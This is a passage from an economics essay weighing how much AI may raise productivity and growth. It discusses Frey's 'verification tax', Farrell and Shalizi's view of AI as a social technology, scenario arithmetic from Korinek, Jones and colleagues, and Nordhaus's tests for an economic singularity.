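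Frey's explanation is that computers mostly did old jobs faster without making things up. A spreadsheet does not make up its results, and a page found online contains the same facts as the page in the library. AI can produce a convincing falsehood, so anyone responsible for the result has to check it, which Frey calls a "verification tax".

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in a court filing. Frey also compares two experiments. In one, an AI assistant made customer support workers about 14 per cent more productive. Their work is standardised, and mistakes in it are easy to see. In the other, AI made experienced programmers about 19 per cent slower, largely because of the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, and correcting the results.

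The programmers were using tools from early 2025, so that trial is weak evidence about today's models. The European Central Bank's survey supports Frey's argument better. AI users who did not complete more work most often cited extra time spent reviewing. But most users did complete more work, so reviewing reduced the gains but did not usually cancel them.

Frey's prediction depends on firms continuing to spend a lot of time checking AI's work. A firm that spends six minutes checking each of 100 documents needs ten hours, but only one hour if it checks a tenth of them. It can safely check fewer once mistakes are rare or easy to fix. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Frey thinks firms will need records of what AI did, clear professional standards and suitable insurance, all of which take longer to develop than a new model. Firms could also make checking harder by hiring fewer junior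 staff, who would otherwise have become the experts able to do it.

For now, business expectations are closer to Frey's view than to the optimists'. The executives' forecast of 1.4 per cent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, about a quarter of what computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1996 and 2001.

### AI as a social technology

Surveys that count users and hours of use could miss some of AI's main effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies because these reorganise relationships between people. They see AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. It included steam and electricity, but also new ways of running large organisations, which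 economists of general-purpose technologies have tended to neglect.

Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets, bureaucracies and AI all make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A price sums up a lot about how scarce something is and how much people want it. A census reduces millions of lives to a few categories. A language model summarises an enormous body of writing and connects its users to the people who wrote it, though users feel they are dealing only with a machine.

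Every AI summary leaves something out, and this can shift power between groups. Language models learn to do well on average, which can mean doing worse in rare situations. If officials at a benefits office read AI summaries instead of each applicant's file, the office might handle twice as many cases, which would look like a gain in productivity. But people with unusual circumstances might be refused more often, and productivity figures would not show that.

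This usefully corrects the diffusion test, because print changed religion and schooling much more than it changed measured productivity. But Farrell and Shalizi's approach gives a forecaster little to score, because they say people can only study the consequences as they happen, not predict them. A researcher could still turn the idea into measurements, for example by comparing how often the benefits office's decisions are overturned on appeal before and after it adopts AI.

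### How much AI could add to growth

A simple formula can turn assumptions about diffusion into an estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity:

> Productivity gain ≈ share of output affected × share of that work using AI × cost saved

Like Fogel's social saving, this multiplies the amount of work by the saving on each unit. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a version of it for the three Anthropic scenarios that Coyle discussed. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of the tasks people do by the start of 2030. Labour receives 60 per cent of national income, so those tasks represent 18 per cent of output. People use AI for 40 per cent of this work, and it cuts the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 per cent:

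> 0.18 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity by about 3 per cent over six years, an average of roughly half a percentage point a year. Korinek and colleagues assume growth of 1 per cent a year without AI, so the threshold of three to five times normal growth would be 3 to 5 per cent. Even if the whole gain came in 2028 and 2029, growth would reach only about 2.6 per cent in those years.

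The rows below vary the assumptions to show what it would take to reach the threshold. The first is the Anthropic scenario and the others are illustrations.

| Case | Output affected | Share of that work using AI | Cost saved (logarithmic) | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle scenario, 2030 | 18% | 40% | 0.45 | 3% |
| The same, with AI used for all of that work | 18% | 100% | 0.45 | 8% |
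| AI affects 70% of tasks and saves more | 42% | 80% | 0.60 | 20% |

If the gain in the last row took ten years, AI would add 2 points a year and just reach the bottom of the threshold, but it would fall well short if the gain took thirty. The estimate leaves out entirely new products, and it will be too high if the assumed saving ignores the time people spend checking.

The next table compares output in the three scenarios with that of an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year without AI.

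| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Annual growth by 2030 | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | 29 |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 13 |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 15.4% | 5 |

Even the extreme scenario reaches only about half of the 30 per cent growth threshold, but it would still be a huge change. AI would do almost half of today's cognitive work, labour's share of income would fall from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations would be unemployed. The middle scenario would prove Frey wrong, because AI would be adding more than 3 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, well above what computers added at their peak.

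Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their three scenarios, so these are not forecasts. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied an outcome close to the middle scenario. The scenarios differ mostly after 2027, so today's small effects are compatible with all three.

The model leaves out robots and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Partly for this reason, faster research adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Someone who expects AI to accelerate AI research would consider the model's results too low.

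Economists have another reason to doubt that AI will produce explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, much as Coyle does, that the work AI does well could become a small part of the economy. Growth would then depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

Suppose each unit of output takes 100 hours of human work, and AI comes to do 80 of them at no cost. People still have to do the other 20, so output per hour of human work can rise at most fivefold. If that fivefold rise took fifty years, output per hour would grow by 3.3 per cent a year, but if it took ten, it would grow by more than 17 per cent a year. Whether a technology passes a growth threshold can therefore depend on how fast it spreads, even when its final effect is the same.

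### Nordhaus's tests for acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looks for early signs of a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI make the economy grow faster and faster. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as human labour.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly buyers switch to an input when it becomes cheaper. If the price of computing halves relative to the price of labour and the elasticity is 2, firms use four times as much computing per hour of labour, so their spending on computing doubles relative to labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and their relative spending on computing falls by about 30 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, computing therefore accounts for a growing share of the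 economy as it gets cheaper, while with an elasticity of 0.5 the economy still depends on labour, as in Aghion and colleagues' argument.

In 2021 Nordhaus published a version with six tests. The main signs to look for are these:

| Sign | Why it would appear before a singularity |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | The work left for people no longer holds back growth |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Each improvement helps to produce the next |
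| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners earn more of the income |
| Capital rises compared with output | Society builds machines faster than its output grows |
| Information capital's share rises | Computers and software replace other equipment |

A rising capital share can speed up growth by itself. In the simplest model that Aghion and colleagues discuss, if productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, a fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 10 per cent would raise long-run growth in output per worker from 1.7 to 10 per cent a year.

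Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that the singularity was not near. Futurism reported that only two of the seven signs in an early version of his paper were present. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the 2021 version, productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up if a singularity were approaching, and the tests suggested that no singularity would come before 2100.

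Those results predate ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's indicators over time, with rules for judging how strongly each one points to a takeoff in growth. The lab uses several indicators so that one unusual figure does not determine the result, and warns that even if every indicator were positive, this would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

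The evidence in the Federal Reserve review is mixed on two of the signs. The surge in data centres adds to information capital, as Nordhaus's theory predicts, but most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI could have caused it. Overbuilding data centres would also increase information capital for a few years, so a further rise in productivity growth would be more convincing evidence of acceleration than more construction.
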